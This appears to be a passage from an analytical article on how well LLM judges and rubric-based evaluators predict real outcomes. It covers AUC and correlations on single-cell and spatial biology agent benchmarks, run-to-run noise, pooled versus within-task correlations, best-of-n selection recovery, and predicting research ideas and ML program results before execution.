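An AUC of 0.77 corresponds to a d of about 1.04. The implied correlation is 0.46 if half the runs pass and 0.30 if 10% pass. At the benchmark's pass rate, it is 0.32, slightly above the reported 0.29.

The Spearman correlation can be calculated without assuming anything about the shape of the curves. Apart from the effect of tied scores, it equals √12 × √(p(1 − p)) × (AUC − 0.5) in any large sample. With 11.7% of runs passing (p = 0.117), that comes to 0.30, the value Diks and colleagues report. With half passing and the same AUC, it would be 0.47.

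*Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SpatialBench-Long, a second benchmark from the same company. Its 24 tasks use data that record where in a tissue each gene is active. The grading and rubrics are of the same kind as in scBench-Long, and four judges scored 792 of the runs. The AUC was slightly higher than on scBench-Long, but the correlation was slightly lower because the share of runs that passed was only about half as large.

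| | scBench-Long | SpatialBench-Long |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in the comparison of scores and outcomes | 1,061 | 770 |
| Share of runs that passed | 11–12% | about 6% |
| Average rubric score, passing and failing runs | 75.9% and 58.7% | 72.2% and 45.8% |
| Average correlation between two judges | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| AUC | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Pearson correlation, reported | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Pearson correlation, calculated from AUC and base rate | 0.31–0.32 | 0.26 |
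| Pearson correlation if half the runs passed, calculated | 0.46 | 0.50 |

The difference in AUC is too small to mean much, since the 95% interval for SpatialBench-Long alone runs from 0.70 to 0.88. The AUCs don't support the conclusion that the judges did worse on the spatial tasks, though a reader who saw only the correlations would probably draw it.

Even when passes are rare, the correlation can still reach 1 if a judge gives 1 to every pass and 0 to every failure. The low base rate accounts for the drop from 0.46 to about 0.3, but it doesn't explain why the AUC is only 0.77 when a judge reading these transcripts could in principle reach 1.

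Partial credit can also lower the Pearson correlation, even when the rubric scores every pass above every failure. If all the scores together followed a normal distribution, with the passes in the top 11.7%, the correlation would be only 0.61, because scores would also vary widely among the failed runs.

Runs with high rubric scores on scBench-Long are much more likely to pass. Diks and colleagues report "47/106 endpoint passes" in the top tenth of rubric scores. The 106 is almost certainly the number of runs in that tenth. It can't be the total number of passes, because the comparison left out only 7 of the 1,068 runs and so must include at least 118 of the 125 passes. If so, 44% of the runs in the top tenth passed, about four times the overall rate, and the other 59 failed. The normal-curve model predicts about 41 passes there, so it fits reasonably well at the high end too.

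### Three attempts at the same task

Run-to-run noise is another possible limit on the correlation. The paper doesn't give an ICC, but it does report how many tasks each configuration passed at least once, at least twice, and all three times. Subtracting these counts from one another gives the number of cells with exactly one, two or three passes, where a cell is one configuration's three attempts at one task. Of 357 cells, 279 had no passes, 44 had one, 21 had two and 13 had three.

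The sample variance is 1/3 in the 65 cells with one or two passes out of three, and 0 in the rest. Averaged over all 357 cells, the within-cell variance is 0.061. The total variance of the outcome is 0.117 × 0.883 = 0.103, so about 59% of the variance lies between attempts by the same configuration at the same task, and the ICC is about 0.41. A forecaster who knew the true pass rate of every cell, but nothing about the particular run, could reach a correlation of about 0.64 with the outcome. These figures are rough because only 78 cells contain any passes, and those cells come from just 16 tasks.

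Two attempts in the same cell disagree about 12% of the time, close to the rate on the coding benchmarks in the previous section, but the ICC on those benchmarks was much higher, at 0.72 or above. On scBench-Long, every attempt fails in most cells, which lowers the ICC, as it did for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions.

Luck seems to have played a large part in the agents' successes. If one attempt in a cell passed, another attempt in that cell passed only 48% of the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* describes similar behavior on the harder part of BioMysteryBench, a set of 99 questions that specialists wrote for Anthropic. Claude Mythos Preview tried each question five times. On questions that at least one human expert had solved, it nearly always succeeded in all five attempts or in none, but when it solved a question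 that no expert had, it typically did so in one or two of the five attempts.

This noise also makes differences between harnesses hard to interpret. Five models each ran in two harnesses, and each model's number of passes differed between the harnesses on 3 to 6 of the 21 tasks. With three attempts per task in each harness, chance would produce some of these differences even if the two harnesses were equally good. Diks and colleagues take the differences as evidence that the harness matters, which may well be true.

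The four judges read the run itself, including the final answer, so the forecaster's limit of 0.64 does not apply to them. Their correlation with the outcome was still only 0.29. The ICC is also the correlation between two attempts in the same cell, so knowing only whether one other attempt had passed would predict the outcome better, with a correlation of 0.41. The same calculation for all 15 configurations tested on SpatialBench-Long puts 42% of the variance within cells, which gives an ICC of 0.58 and a forecaster's limit of 0.76. The judges' correlation was again far below both.

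### Judges that agree on the wrong thing

Disagreement among the judges explains almost none of the low correlation. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average score of four judges whose scores correlate at 0.90 has a reliability of 0.97. Correcting for the noise would still leave the correlation at 0.29 after rounding. But this corrects only for errors that differ from judge to judge, and all four judges used the same rubric, which could lead them to make the same errors.

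The judges' agreement also comes largely from broad differences between tasks and between models. The averages in the table and the correlation of 0.29 imply a standard deviation of about 19 points across all runs. Among repeated attempts in the same cell, the standard deviation averaged only 6.3 points, barely more than the 5.5 points by which judges differed on a single transcript. The judges may therefore agree much less about which of three attempts was best, yet most of the variation in outcomes is between those attempts. A rubric that mainly records an agent's general approach to a task will give similar scores to its passing and failing attempts.

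This probably results from rewarding partial progress, and the evidence for that explanation is strong. All but 2 of the 1,068 runs earned some rubric credit, and failing runs averaged 58.7% of the points. Passing runs, which ended in the right answer, still missed about a quarter of the points.

In the spatial benchmark, for example, one task asks which gene programs (groups of genes that act together) mark the parts of a lung tumor most closely related to its distant metastases. The agent has maps of gene activity, along with inherited DNA edits that record each cell's ancestry. It must outline the primary tumors, use the edits to match the metastases to regions within them, and find programs that are consistent across several layers of the tumor. An agent could do nearly all of this but check only one layer, include a plausible program that doesn't belong, and fail despite earning most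 of the rubric's points.

Agents seem to fail often at the final inference. In one scBench-Long task, they compared tumor cells attached to T cells with tumor cells alone. An immune-response program was more active in the attached cells, but the data could not show whether contact had caused this, whether it came before contact, or whether some of the RNA had leaked from the T cells. Agents often found relevant signals and then claimed a mechanism, and no configuration passed. In another task, agents had to decide whether one family of signals dominated communication between human and monkey cells. None did, but the agents often chose the family with the most interactions, and only 2 of 50 runs passed.

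Diks and colleagues don't count how many scBench-Long failures were of this kind. For the spatial benchmark, people read 75 transcripts and sorted them by behavior into seven groups. In two of the groups, agents failed despite high rubric scores. In one, the agent did most of the analysis and then chose the wrong final target. In the other, the answer was partly right but left something out, included a wrong item or used a term the grader didn't accept. The other five groups, such as missed metadata and wrong comparisons, account for 37 transcripts, so the two high-scoring groups could cover up to half of the sample. The researchers deliberately picked unusual cases, including high-scoring failures, so the share among all failures could be quite different.

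*GeneBench-Pro*, a paper from OpenAI on a set of 129 biology problems, similarly found that models often complete much of an analysis and notice a warning sign in the data but don't change the decision that depends on it. A rubric that gave points for noticing the warning sign would score such a run much higher than its result warranted.

The judges' scores may also reflect which model wrote the transcript. On the spatial benchmark, Gemini 3.5 Flash tied for the highest pass rate but averaged only 46.5% on the rubrics, while GPT-5.4 averaged about 63% with half as many passes in the same harness. After Diks and colleagues controlled for the task and for how correct the answer was, models' average scores still ranged from 26.8 points below expectation to 11.6 above. All four judges on that benchmark were OpenAI or Anthropic models, and transcripts from those two companies' models scored highest.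 The judges could have favored those transcripts, or it could equally be that the two companies' agents got further before failing. Without judges from other companies, there is no way to tell which.

### Could the exact grader be wrong?

Some runs graded as failures may contain valid answers. Diks and colleagues acknowledge in both papers that exact grading penalizes sound conclusions they didn't anticipate, but neither paper estimates how often this happens. The reviewers of the spatial transcripts flagged possible grading errors separately, but the count is unpublished.

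The evidence is better for SpatialBench, an older set of 159 shorter tasks from the same company. LatchBio's *Human Verification of SpatialBench* reports that independent experts, in two rounds, reproduced the accepted answer on 115 tasks. In one failed attempt, the expert reached the intended biological conclusion but calculated a correlation of 0.85 instead of the expected 0.62, because the expert had normalized the data differently. Not all of the other 44 tasks are faulty, since some experts had too little time and others made mistakes. The rate also doesn't carry over to the long benchmarks, where most answers are terms from a fixed list and the authors had reproduced each answer beforehand.

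Grading errors alone are unlikely to explain an AUC of 0.77. Suppose the judges could tell right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and the grader's only mistake was rejecting some right ones. A passing run would then outscore every run that was really wrong, but would do no better than chance against the wrongly rejected ones. About 46% of the failing runs would have to contain right answers for the AUC to fall to 0.77. Even if every answer to the five tasks that no agent passed were right, those answers would make up only 27% of the failures.

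OpenAI avoids part of the problem on GeneBench-Pro by controlling how the data are generated, so it knows the target answers in advance. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*, this allows exact grading without the effects of answer length seen in rubric scoring.

### Twenty-one rubrics on one scale

The correlation of 0.29 also pools scores from 21 different rubrics. Half the points may be easy to earn on one task but bring an agent close to the answer on another. These differences add variation unrelated to success, which could lower the pooled correlation even if each rubric ranked the attempts at its own task fairly well. The scBench-Long paper doesn't report correlations within tasks.

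In the spatial paper, the average rubric score correlates at 0.36 with what Diks and colleagues call the replicate pass rate, and at 0.34 after they subtract each task's average from both measures. These figures are hard to interpret because the replicate pass rate doesn't appear to be a pass rate. It is above zero for 275 of 714 runs, but the paper reports passes in only 27 of the cells in question, which contain at most 81 runs. The measure probably includes credit for partly correct answers. If so, the 0.34 shows that rubric scores correlate with partial correctness within a task, but not how well they identify the attempt that passed.

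## One evaluator measured within tasks, across runs and across agents

The correlation of 0.29 on scBench-Long comes from pooling all runs across agents and tasks. Grouping the same runs differently could give a much higher or lower correlation.

A run-level correlation treats every run as a separate point. For an agent-level correlation, researchers average the scores and the outcomes of each agent, so 25 agents give 25 points. A within-task correlation compares attempts at the same task. To calculate it, researchers subtract the task's average score from each score and its average outcome from each outcome, then correlate the differences. Some instead calculate a separate correlation for each task and average the results.

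A team deciding whether to trust the evaluator's verdict on a single run needs a high run-level correlation. A team choosing which agent to deploy can rely on the agent-level correlation. A program that makes four attempts at a task and submits the one the evaluator scores highest depends on the within-task correlation.

### Twenty-five agents with fifty runs each

TensorZero, which makes software for building language-model applications, compared two of these groupings on the same data. Mishler's *Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents* describes tests in five environments: a grid puzzle, the word game Wordle, extracting named entities from text, extracting information from non-disclosure agreements, and a business-management task. In each environment, 25 agents with different prompts and small language models completed 50 runs each.

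A program computed the outcome of every run: success or failure in the two games, exact match with the right answer for named entities, overlap with the right answer for contracts, and the number of subtasks completed in business management. A language model wrote the evaluators using a training set, with instructions to make their scores correlate with the outcome as highly as possible.

| Environment | Correlation over single runs, agent averages removed | Correlation over agent averages | Pairs of agents ordered correctly |
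|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.81 | 0.97 | 97% |
| Wordle | 0.41 | 0.96 | 87% |
| Entity extraction | 0.08 | 0.75 | 82% |
| Contract extraction | 0.28 | 0.43 | 64% |
| Business management | 0.22 | 0.50 | 64% |

The correlations in the single-run column are stricter than ordinary run-level correlations because Mishler first subtracted each agent's averages, which removes differences between agents. They still aren't within-task correlations, because one agent's 50 runs probably cover different puzzles or documents. Part of the evaluator's 0.41 on Wordle may therefore come from distinguishing hard words from easy ones.

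The very low value for entity extraction comes partly from the choice of statistic. The evaluator gives partial credit while the outcome is all or nothing, a mismatch that also affected the biology rubrics. The Spearman correlation for the same runs is 0.27.

These results come from a vendor's report of its own test, on a page that also promotes its software, and Mishler presents them as an illustration. In contract extraction and business management, the evaluator put about 108 of the 300 pairs of agents in the wrong order. Even in Wordle, where the agent-level correlation is 0.96, it put about 39 pairs in the wrong order. A few very strong or very weak agents can produce a high Pearson correlation even when agents with similar performance are hard to rank.

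The average score and the average outcome also come from the same 50 runs. With 50 runs and a success rate near one half, the standard error is 7 percentage points, so chance alone could reverse the ranking of two agents that are a few points apart. The last column therefore measures how well the evaluator agrees with what happened in those runs, which is easier than predicting which agent will do better in the next 50.

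### Why averaging helps, and when it doesn't

Suppose a judge passes 60% of successful runs and 40% of failed ones. If half of all runs succeed, its verdicts correlate with outcomes at only 0.20. But on average it will pass 50% of the runs of an agent that succeeds half the time, and 48% of the runs of one that succeeds 40% of the time. With enough runs per agent, the better agent will have the higher pass rate. The correlation between pass rates and success rates across such agents therefore approaches 1, even though the judge's verdict on a single run is a poor guide to whether that run succeeded.

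The comparison takes many more runs with the weak judge, because the judge shrinks a difference of 10 percentage points to 2. Putting the two agents in the right order 95% of the time takes about 3,400 runs of each, compared with about 130 if the team can observe outcomes directly. The ratio is roughly one over the square of the run-level correlation, or 25. Mishler notes that halving the difference between the agents quadruples the number of runs needed, as halving the correlation does.

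Mishler also runs a simulation in which 30 runs per agent are enough even for a "very noisy" evaluator, but the conditions are favorable. The two agents' average true scores are 0.6 and 0.3, and based on the published noise levels, the evaluator still correlates with the true scores at roughly 0.6 within each agent. In three of the five real environments, the correlation over single runs was below 0.3.

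All of this assumes that the evaluator's errors average out to the same amount for every agent. For agents A and B,

difference in average scores = difference in true quality + difference in average error

More runs reduce the random error in both averages but don't change the last term. Suppose the weaker agent in the example writes more polished reports, so the judge passes 45% of its failed runs instead of 40%. The weaker agent's average then rises from 48% to 51%, above the better agent's 50%, and a larger test would make the team more confident in choosing the weaker agent.

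*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) likewise argues that a judge's error rates can depend on the transcripts it reads, so rates measured on one agent may not hold for another. A bias does not change which agent ranks higher if it is the same for all agents, or if it favors the worse agent by less than that agent's true disadvantage. The risk of a wrong ranking is therefore greatest for agents of similar quality, which could include successive versions of the same product.

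The agent-level correlations of 0.43 and 0.50 could come from this kind of bias, or the agents might be so similar that 50 runs are too few to tell them apart. More runs would raise the correlation only in the second case.

### A correlation that turns negative when tasks are pooled

An agent-level correlation can also look much better than the evaluator's performance on individual tasks. *GRACE-DS* (Tsymbalov, Epifanov et al., 2026) tested agents that build predictive models from tables of data. The agents used eight language models on ten tasks, under 15 "regimes", or sets of rules for how an agent may work. The simplest regime allows a single attempt, while others let the agent plan, inspect the data, build models and correct mistakes over several steps.

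The evaluator is a formula and uses no language-model judge. Before penalties, measured performance makes up 55% of the reward, automatic checks of the code and working process 30%, and coverage of the plan 15%. The outcome is the finished model's score on hidden test data, scaled so that a trivial baseline gets 0 and a reference model gets 1.

Tsymbalov and colleagues averaged all the runs in each regime and found a Pearson correlation of 0.87 between reward and hidden-test quality. Within tasks, the Spearman correlation averaged only 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.43. It was positive on nine tasks and −0.12 on the tenth. When they pooled single runs from all ten tasks, the correlation was slightly negative.

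The paper's appendix describes the negative value as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds inside each group weakens or reverses when the groups are combined. For example, rewards might range from 0.6 to 0.7 and quality from 0.3 to 0.4 on one task, while on another rewards range from 0.4 to 0.5 and quality from 0.8 to 0.9. Within each task, runs with higher rewards have higher quality. In the combined data, higher rewards go with lower quality, because agents do worse on the task with higher rewards. The pooled correlation mostly reflects differences between tasks, so it is a poor guide to whether the reward can direct an agent's work on any one task.

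The 0.87 is also less reliable than it looks because it leaves out runs that never received a hidden-test score, whereas the within-task figure counts them as zero. For the seven main regimes, the published averages give a correlation of 0.90 without the unscored runs and 0.16 with them.

Most of that drop comes from one regime, in which the agent kept its workspace but had no prescribed stages. This agent earned the highest average reward of the seven. The models it completed were good, with an average quality of 0.76, but about 31% of its runs ended without a score. Counting those runs as zero lowers its average quality to 0.53, the worst of the seven. Without this regime, the correlation would be 0.78, which shows how unstable a correlation over a handful of agents can be.

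The within-task correlation of 0.30 may be inflated, because the final reward can include performance on the hidden test, which is part of the outcome. When Tsymbalov and colleagues used only the rewards from earlier steps and excluded all hidden-test terms, the average correlation fell to 0.18. A reward based only on measured performance had a correlation of 0.24. One based only on checks of the agent's code and process predicted little about how well its model would do, with a correlation of 0.05 and an interval that included zero.

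Each task's runs also come from several models and regimes. Some of the remaining correlation may come from the evaluator distinguishing stronger configurations from weaker ones, which wouldn't help to choose among repeated attempts by the same configuration.

### Splitting a pooled correlation into two parts

A simple identity shows how much of a pooled Pearson correlation comes from differences between tasks. Write B for the share of variance that lies between tasks and W for the share within them, with subscripts S for the scores and Y for the outcomes. Then

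r(pooled) = r(between) × √(B_S × B_Y) + r(within) × √(W_S × W_Y)

Here r(between) is the correlation of the task averages, and r(within) is the correlation of the deviations from those averages. The identity holds because every score is a task average plus a deviation, and the deviations sum to zero within each task, so they don't covary with the averages. The total covariance is therefore the covariance of the averages plus that of the deviations, and dividing by the overall standard deviations gives the formula. With many runs per task, B_Y is the outcome's ICC.

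*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports the figures needed to apply it. The study covers single chat replies rather than agents, so a prompt stands in for a task and a response for an attempt. It uses 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt has four responses from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores included in the dataset.

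| | Between prompts | Within prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in GPT-5's scores | 74% | 26% |
| Share of variance in reference scores | 81% | 19% |
| Correlation | 0.53 (calculated) | 0.27 |
| Contribution to the overall correlation of 0.47 (calculated) | 0.41 | 0.06 |

Nearly all of the overall correlation comes from agreement about which prompts tend to get good responses. With the same variance shares, the overall correlation would still be 0.41 for a judge with no ability to compare responses to the same prompt, and only 0.63 for one that compared them perfectly. A researcher who saw 0.47 could therefore easily mistake it for moderate skill at choosing responses.

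The overall and within-prompt correlations are closer when outcomes vary mainly within prompts. On a set of 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, only 30% of the variance in correctness was between problems. The overall correlation was 0.38 and the within-problem correlation was 0.30.

### Choosing the best of several responses

The practical use for a within-task correlation is best-of-n selection, in which a system generates n attempts and keeps the one with the highest score. Landesberg measures the benefit as recovery:

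recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best choice − quality of a random choice)

All three qualities are averages over prompts. A judge that chooses at random has a recovery of 0%, and one that always finds the best response has 100%. GPT-5's scores recovered 21% of the possible gain from four responses.

In an idealized case, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation. Suppose scores and quality both follow normal curves within each prompt and no scores are tied. On average, the highest of four scores is about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and so is the highest of four qualities. If scores and quality correlate at r, the top-scoring response has an expected quality r × 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. Dividing this by 1.03, the expected quality of the best response, gives r.

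For GPT-5 this predicts a recovery of 27%, somewhat more than the 21% observed. Landesberg attributes the shortfall largely to ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs, so the choice was often random. The number of available scores is probably not the main problem, because moving from continuous scores to 20 levels in Landesberg's simulation reduced recovery by less than 3 percentage points. Ties this common suggest that, for any one prompt, GPT-5 gave most responses one of very few scores.

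Asking the evaluator to compare responses directly can recover some of the lost information. GPT-5 tied 60% of 7,000 pairs of responses when it scored each response separately, but only 4% when it compared the two. Recovery rose from 21% to 61%, although 500 of the pairs were easy because one response was deliberately bad. In small tests where the evaluator compared every pair among four responses, recovery instead fell from 26% to 12% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 80% to 69% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts.

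Landesberg repeated the main measurement with five other judges on 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Recovery is close to the within-prompt correlation for every judge. The overall correlation is higher than both, so it overstates how useful each judge would be for choosing responses. But it ranks all five judges in the correct order of recovery, while the within-prompt correlation does not order Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini correctly. The overall correlation may therefore still identify the better judge when the prompts and responses are fixed.

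Comparisons across datasets are much less reliable. When Landesberg included a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at separating the four similar responses. Recalibrating each judge's scores with an increasing function fitted to the reference scores also raised the overall correlation, by about 23% on average. Recovery barely changed, because an increasing function keeps the responses in the same order.

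The main test mixes responses from different models and system prompts, but many systems sample several responses from a single model. Landesberg tested that case with 24 prompts and four responses each, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2's scores as the reference. The overall correlation was 0.70 and the within-prompt correlation 0.29, but recovery was only 2%. The test is too small to give a reliable figure for recovery, but it suggests that selection can bring almost no benefit even when the overall correlation is high. This can happen because each choice depends on one score per response, whereas a comparison of agents can average scores over repeated runs.

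### Choosing among an agent's attempts

The same measure of recovery is available for agents that do office work. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes its own checks for each task. Some are pass-or-fail tests, such as recalculating a percentage in a report from the source data, and others grade quality. The system tries the checks on deliberately flawed examples and repairs the checks before using them.

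In each round, the agent produces three candidates. It makes a plain one from the task description alone, revises another in response to failed checks, and makes the third with guidance on a possible approach. Three language models read the files and check results, then rank the candidates, and another model settles their disagreements. The system selects using these rankings rather than a single numerical score, and it keeps the plain candidate unless another ranks above it and passes every test that the plain one passed.

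Feng and colleagues ran three rounds on each of the 50 tasks in WorkBuddy Bench Office and the 104 task versions they used from Claw-Eval. Both benchmarks score finished work from 0 to 100.

| | WorkBuddy Bench Office | Claw-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, random choice | 80.4 | 89.1 |
| Average score, always the revised candidate | 81.1 | 91.0 |
| Average score, system's choice | 82.2 | 91.5 |
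| Average score, best candidate | 87.5 | 95.1 |
| Recovery, always the revised candidate | 10% | 31% |
| Recovery, system's choice | 26% | 39% |

The system's choice beat random choice on both benchmarks, with 95% intervals that exclude zero. But the three candidates come from different procedures, and the revised one tends to be better. A rule that always picks the revision gets this advantage without reading any of the work. The system scored 1.1 points higher than that rule on WorkBuddy Bench Office and 0.5 points higher on Claw-Eval, but both intervals include zero. On Claw-Eval, the rule found the best candidate more often, in 66% of rounds compared with 59%. The results don't establish whether the panel adds anything beyond knowing how each candidate was made.

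Feng and colleagues also report that the checks agree with the benchmark graders on 82% and 81% of candidate pairs, much higher than the recovery of 26% or 39%. But the agreement figures count a pair as correct unless the checks reverse the grader's order, so pairs that the checks score equally count as agreement. The figures also rank candidates by the share of checks passed, whereas the panel makes the actual choice. The system may have seen some of the candidates while it was building the checks, so agreement on new work could be lower.

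Even a perfect evaluator probably couldn't have recovered the whole gap, because both benchmarks use a language-model judge for part of the grade and its verdicts can vary. In the idealized case above, the highest recovery an evaluator can achieve equals the within-task ceiling on its correlation with the recorded grade. If 80% of the variance in grades among candidates for the same task would repeat on regrading, a perfect evaluator would recover about 89% of the gap (the square root of 0.80). Feng and colleagues' intervals don't include this variation, because they treat the recorded grades as fixed, so readers can't tell from their data how much of the remaining gap a better evaluator could recover.

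## Judging ideas and programs before they are run

The evaluators in the last two sections scored work that an agent had already done. An evaluator that rates a proposal has less information, because somebody still has to implement the proposal, fix what breaks and decide what to try next. The correlation between its scores and the outcomes may therefore have a ceiling well below 1, as with the plan judge in the first section. Measuring that ceiling requires carrying out the same proposal several times, and each attempt can take hours of computing or weeks of work. None of the studies below repeated its main set of proposals, although one came close.

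### Forty-three research ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether experts' ratings of research ideas held up after other researchers carried the ideas out. The ideas came from the team's earlier study and proposed new ways of prompting language models. Human experts wrote 19 of them, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the other 24.

Each of 43 researchers named their preferred topics and received a random idea from those topics, with no indication of who or what had written it. They could adjust the experimental details but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the projects from 1 to 10, with four or five reviewers per project. The last two columns below show the correlation between ideas' average scores before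 and after execution.

| Measure | AI ideas, before and after | Change | Human ideas, before and after | Change | Correlation, AI ideas | Correlation, human ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78, 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91, 4.90 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | 5.65, 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40, 4.48 | +0.08 | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00, 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83, 4.78 | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
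| Overall | 5.38, 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60, 3.97 | −0.63 | −0.09 | 0.16 |

Before execution, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. After execution they scored lower on all four, but the differences are not significant when each idea counts once. When each of the 181 reviews counts separately, the human ideas score significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and the overall score. But the reviews of one project all reflect the same execution, so they aren't independent evidence about the idea.

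The correlations are weak apart from the one for excitement among AI ideas, which is −0.32 (−0.39 by Spearman's method). The AI ideas that reviewers found more exciting on paper tended to become less exciting projects. But with only 24 ideas, the 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.09, so the true correlation could be zero. The correlation of −0.09 for overall scores is just as uncertain, and its true value could be 0.3.

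### What noise can't explain

Execution may add noise to the results. A researcher might choose an unsuitable dataset or tune the method badly, so the same idea would have scored quite differently if someone else had tested it. Even a perfect judge's scores would then correlate only weakly with the results. Alternatively, reviewers may reward ideas for qualities that don't hold up in testing, such as a bold claim that turns out to be false.

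Noise alone can't produce a fall that is so much larger for AI ideas. If execution adds errors that are as often positive as negative, they mostly cancel over 24 ideas, and the group's average stays about where it was. The errors might instead be mostly negative, because a mistake can ruin a project more easily than luck can save one. But the researchers received their ideas at random, so human ideas would suffer from the same mistakes and fall by about the same amount. Stricter standards for a finished paper would also lower both averages, which may be why the overall score of human ideas fell by 0.63. Subtracting one fall from the other removes everything that affects both groups equally:

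fall for AI ideas − fall for human ideas = extra overrating of AI ideas + extra harm to AI ideas in execution + chance

Noise affects only the last term. Si and colleagues found that the difference was significant on every measure, with adjusted p-values from 0.001 to 0.025, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The team did not use the scores to assign ideas. If they had picked AI ideas for their high scores, regression to the mean could have produced a similar one-sided fall, because those scores would have been partly due to lucky reviews.

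The second term probably explains only a small part of the difference. Six of the AI ideas, and none of the human ones, proposed evaluations by people that the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. For one of these ideas, a reviewer had singled out the planned study with native speakers as a major contribution, and a later reviewer complained that the study was missing. But the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores when the team excluded all six. Reviewers also rated the two groups of projects as almost equally faithful to the original ideas.

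Overrating is therefore the most likely cause, and the written reviews support this. Reviewers of the ideas often assumed that the method would work, while reviewers of the projects had the results and also noticed missing comparisons, weak experimental designs and high computing requirements. Some of these flaws were visible from the start. For example, one AI idea called for an experiment on a dataset that doesn't exist.

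The overrating doesn't explain the low correlations. Subtracting two points from every AI idea's original score would remove most of the bias in the overall scores, but it wouldn't change the correlation among the AI ideas. That correlation could be low because reviewers can't tell good AI ideas from bad ones or because noise in execution hides the difference.

To tell these explanations apart, Si and colleagues would have had to give each idea to at least two researchers, which they didn't do. If the results of two executions of the same idea correlated at 0.5, the ceiling would be about 0.71, and correlations near zero would point to poor judgement by the reviewers. If they correlated at only 0.05, the ceiling would be about 0.22, and no reviewer could have done much better.

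### Which of two programs will score higher?

Machine-learning programs take less work to test than research ideas, and a computer can score the results. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 895 programs that two agents had written for 26 tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark based on past data-science competitions. They paired programs for the same task and dropped pairs with no clear winner, leaving 18,438. For each pair, a language model read both programs, the task description and a report on the data, then predicted which program scored better on hidden test data.

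DeepSeek-V3.2 was right on 61.5% of pairs and GPT-5.1 on 58.8%. A rule that favors the more complex program was right on 50.8%, barely better than guessing. Among tasks with more than 1,000 pairs, DeepSeek's accuracy ranged from 49% for predicting volcanic eruptions to 76% for matching patent phrases. Ranking several programs was harder. In lists of five, the top-ranked program was the best 31% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

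These accuracies are averages over three runs of the predictions and vary by only a few tenths of a percentage point, so the models' answers are stable overall. But Zheng and colleagues didn't rerun the programs, so this small variation doesn't show whether the programs would finish in the same order again, and it doesn't help to estimate the ceiling.

Zheng and colleagues suggest a ceiling of 72.2% instead. An agent that runs a program usually gets a validation score, which the program computes on part of the data it was given. In 72.2% of pairs, the program with the better validation score also had the better test score, and the researchers argue that predicting from code can't beat running it.

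That figure is a useful benchmark but not a limit, because validation scores predict test scores imperfectly. A program can overfit, learning accidental features of the data it was developed on, and a careful reader may see that risk in the code. In one of the paper's examples, the model correctly chose a simple method over a large neural network because the dataset was small.

### Training on real results

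Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, trained a model called ForeCritic on 5,000 pairs from the same collection. They call this type of evaluator a World Reward Model because it learns from the results of real runs rather than people's preferences. Given the task description, the data report and both programs, ForeCritic estimates the probability that each program would win. It was right on 79.4% of 12,438 held-out pairs, compared with 53% to 62% for general-purpose judges and 54.5% for the model they started from.

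The paper also proves a limit on accuracy for this kind of choice, which corresponds to the ceiling on correlations. Suppose that, given everything in the text, program A has a 70% chance of beating program B. A selector that picks A will be right 70% of the time, and no selector can do better. Across all pairs, the highest possible accuracy is the average of the larger probability in each pair. Reasoning at length about how each program would run can bring a model closer to this limit but can't raise it, because the model still has only the same text. Such reasoning raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 55.9% to 61.3% in Zheng and colleagues' tests. In Lee and colleagues' tests, it raised the accuracy of the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B only from 52.8% to 53.1%.

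The ceiling must be at least as high as the accuracy of the best evaluator that uses the same inputs. Finding this lower bound doesn't require repeating any runs. If ForeCritic can reach 79.4% from the text, then 61.5% was not the ceiling, and the general-purpose judges were missing something in the programs.

But 79.4% may be too high to serve as this lower limit, because each program appears in about 41 pairs on average and can be in both training and held-out pairs. If a program got an unusually good score in its only recorded run, it wins many of its training pairs, and ForeCritic can learn to favor it. The held-out pairs use the same recorded score, so ForeCritic is then marked correct for predicting a lucky result that it couldn't have inferred from the code. This breaks the independence assumption behind the ceiling, so ForeCritic's accuracy could exceed it.

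This problem does not affect the 501 pairs in which neither program appeared in training. ForeCritic was right on 71.5% of them. The starting model also did worse on these pairs than on the full held-out set, at 48.1%, so they may be harder than average. Training improved accuracy by 23 percentage points on these pairs and by 25 on the full set, which suggests that memorizing lucky results explains little of the gain.

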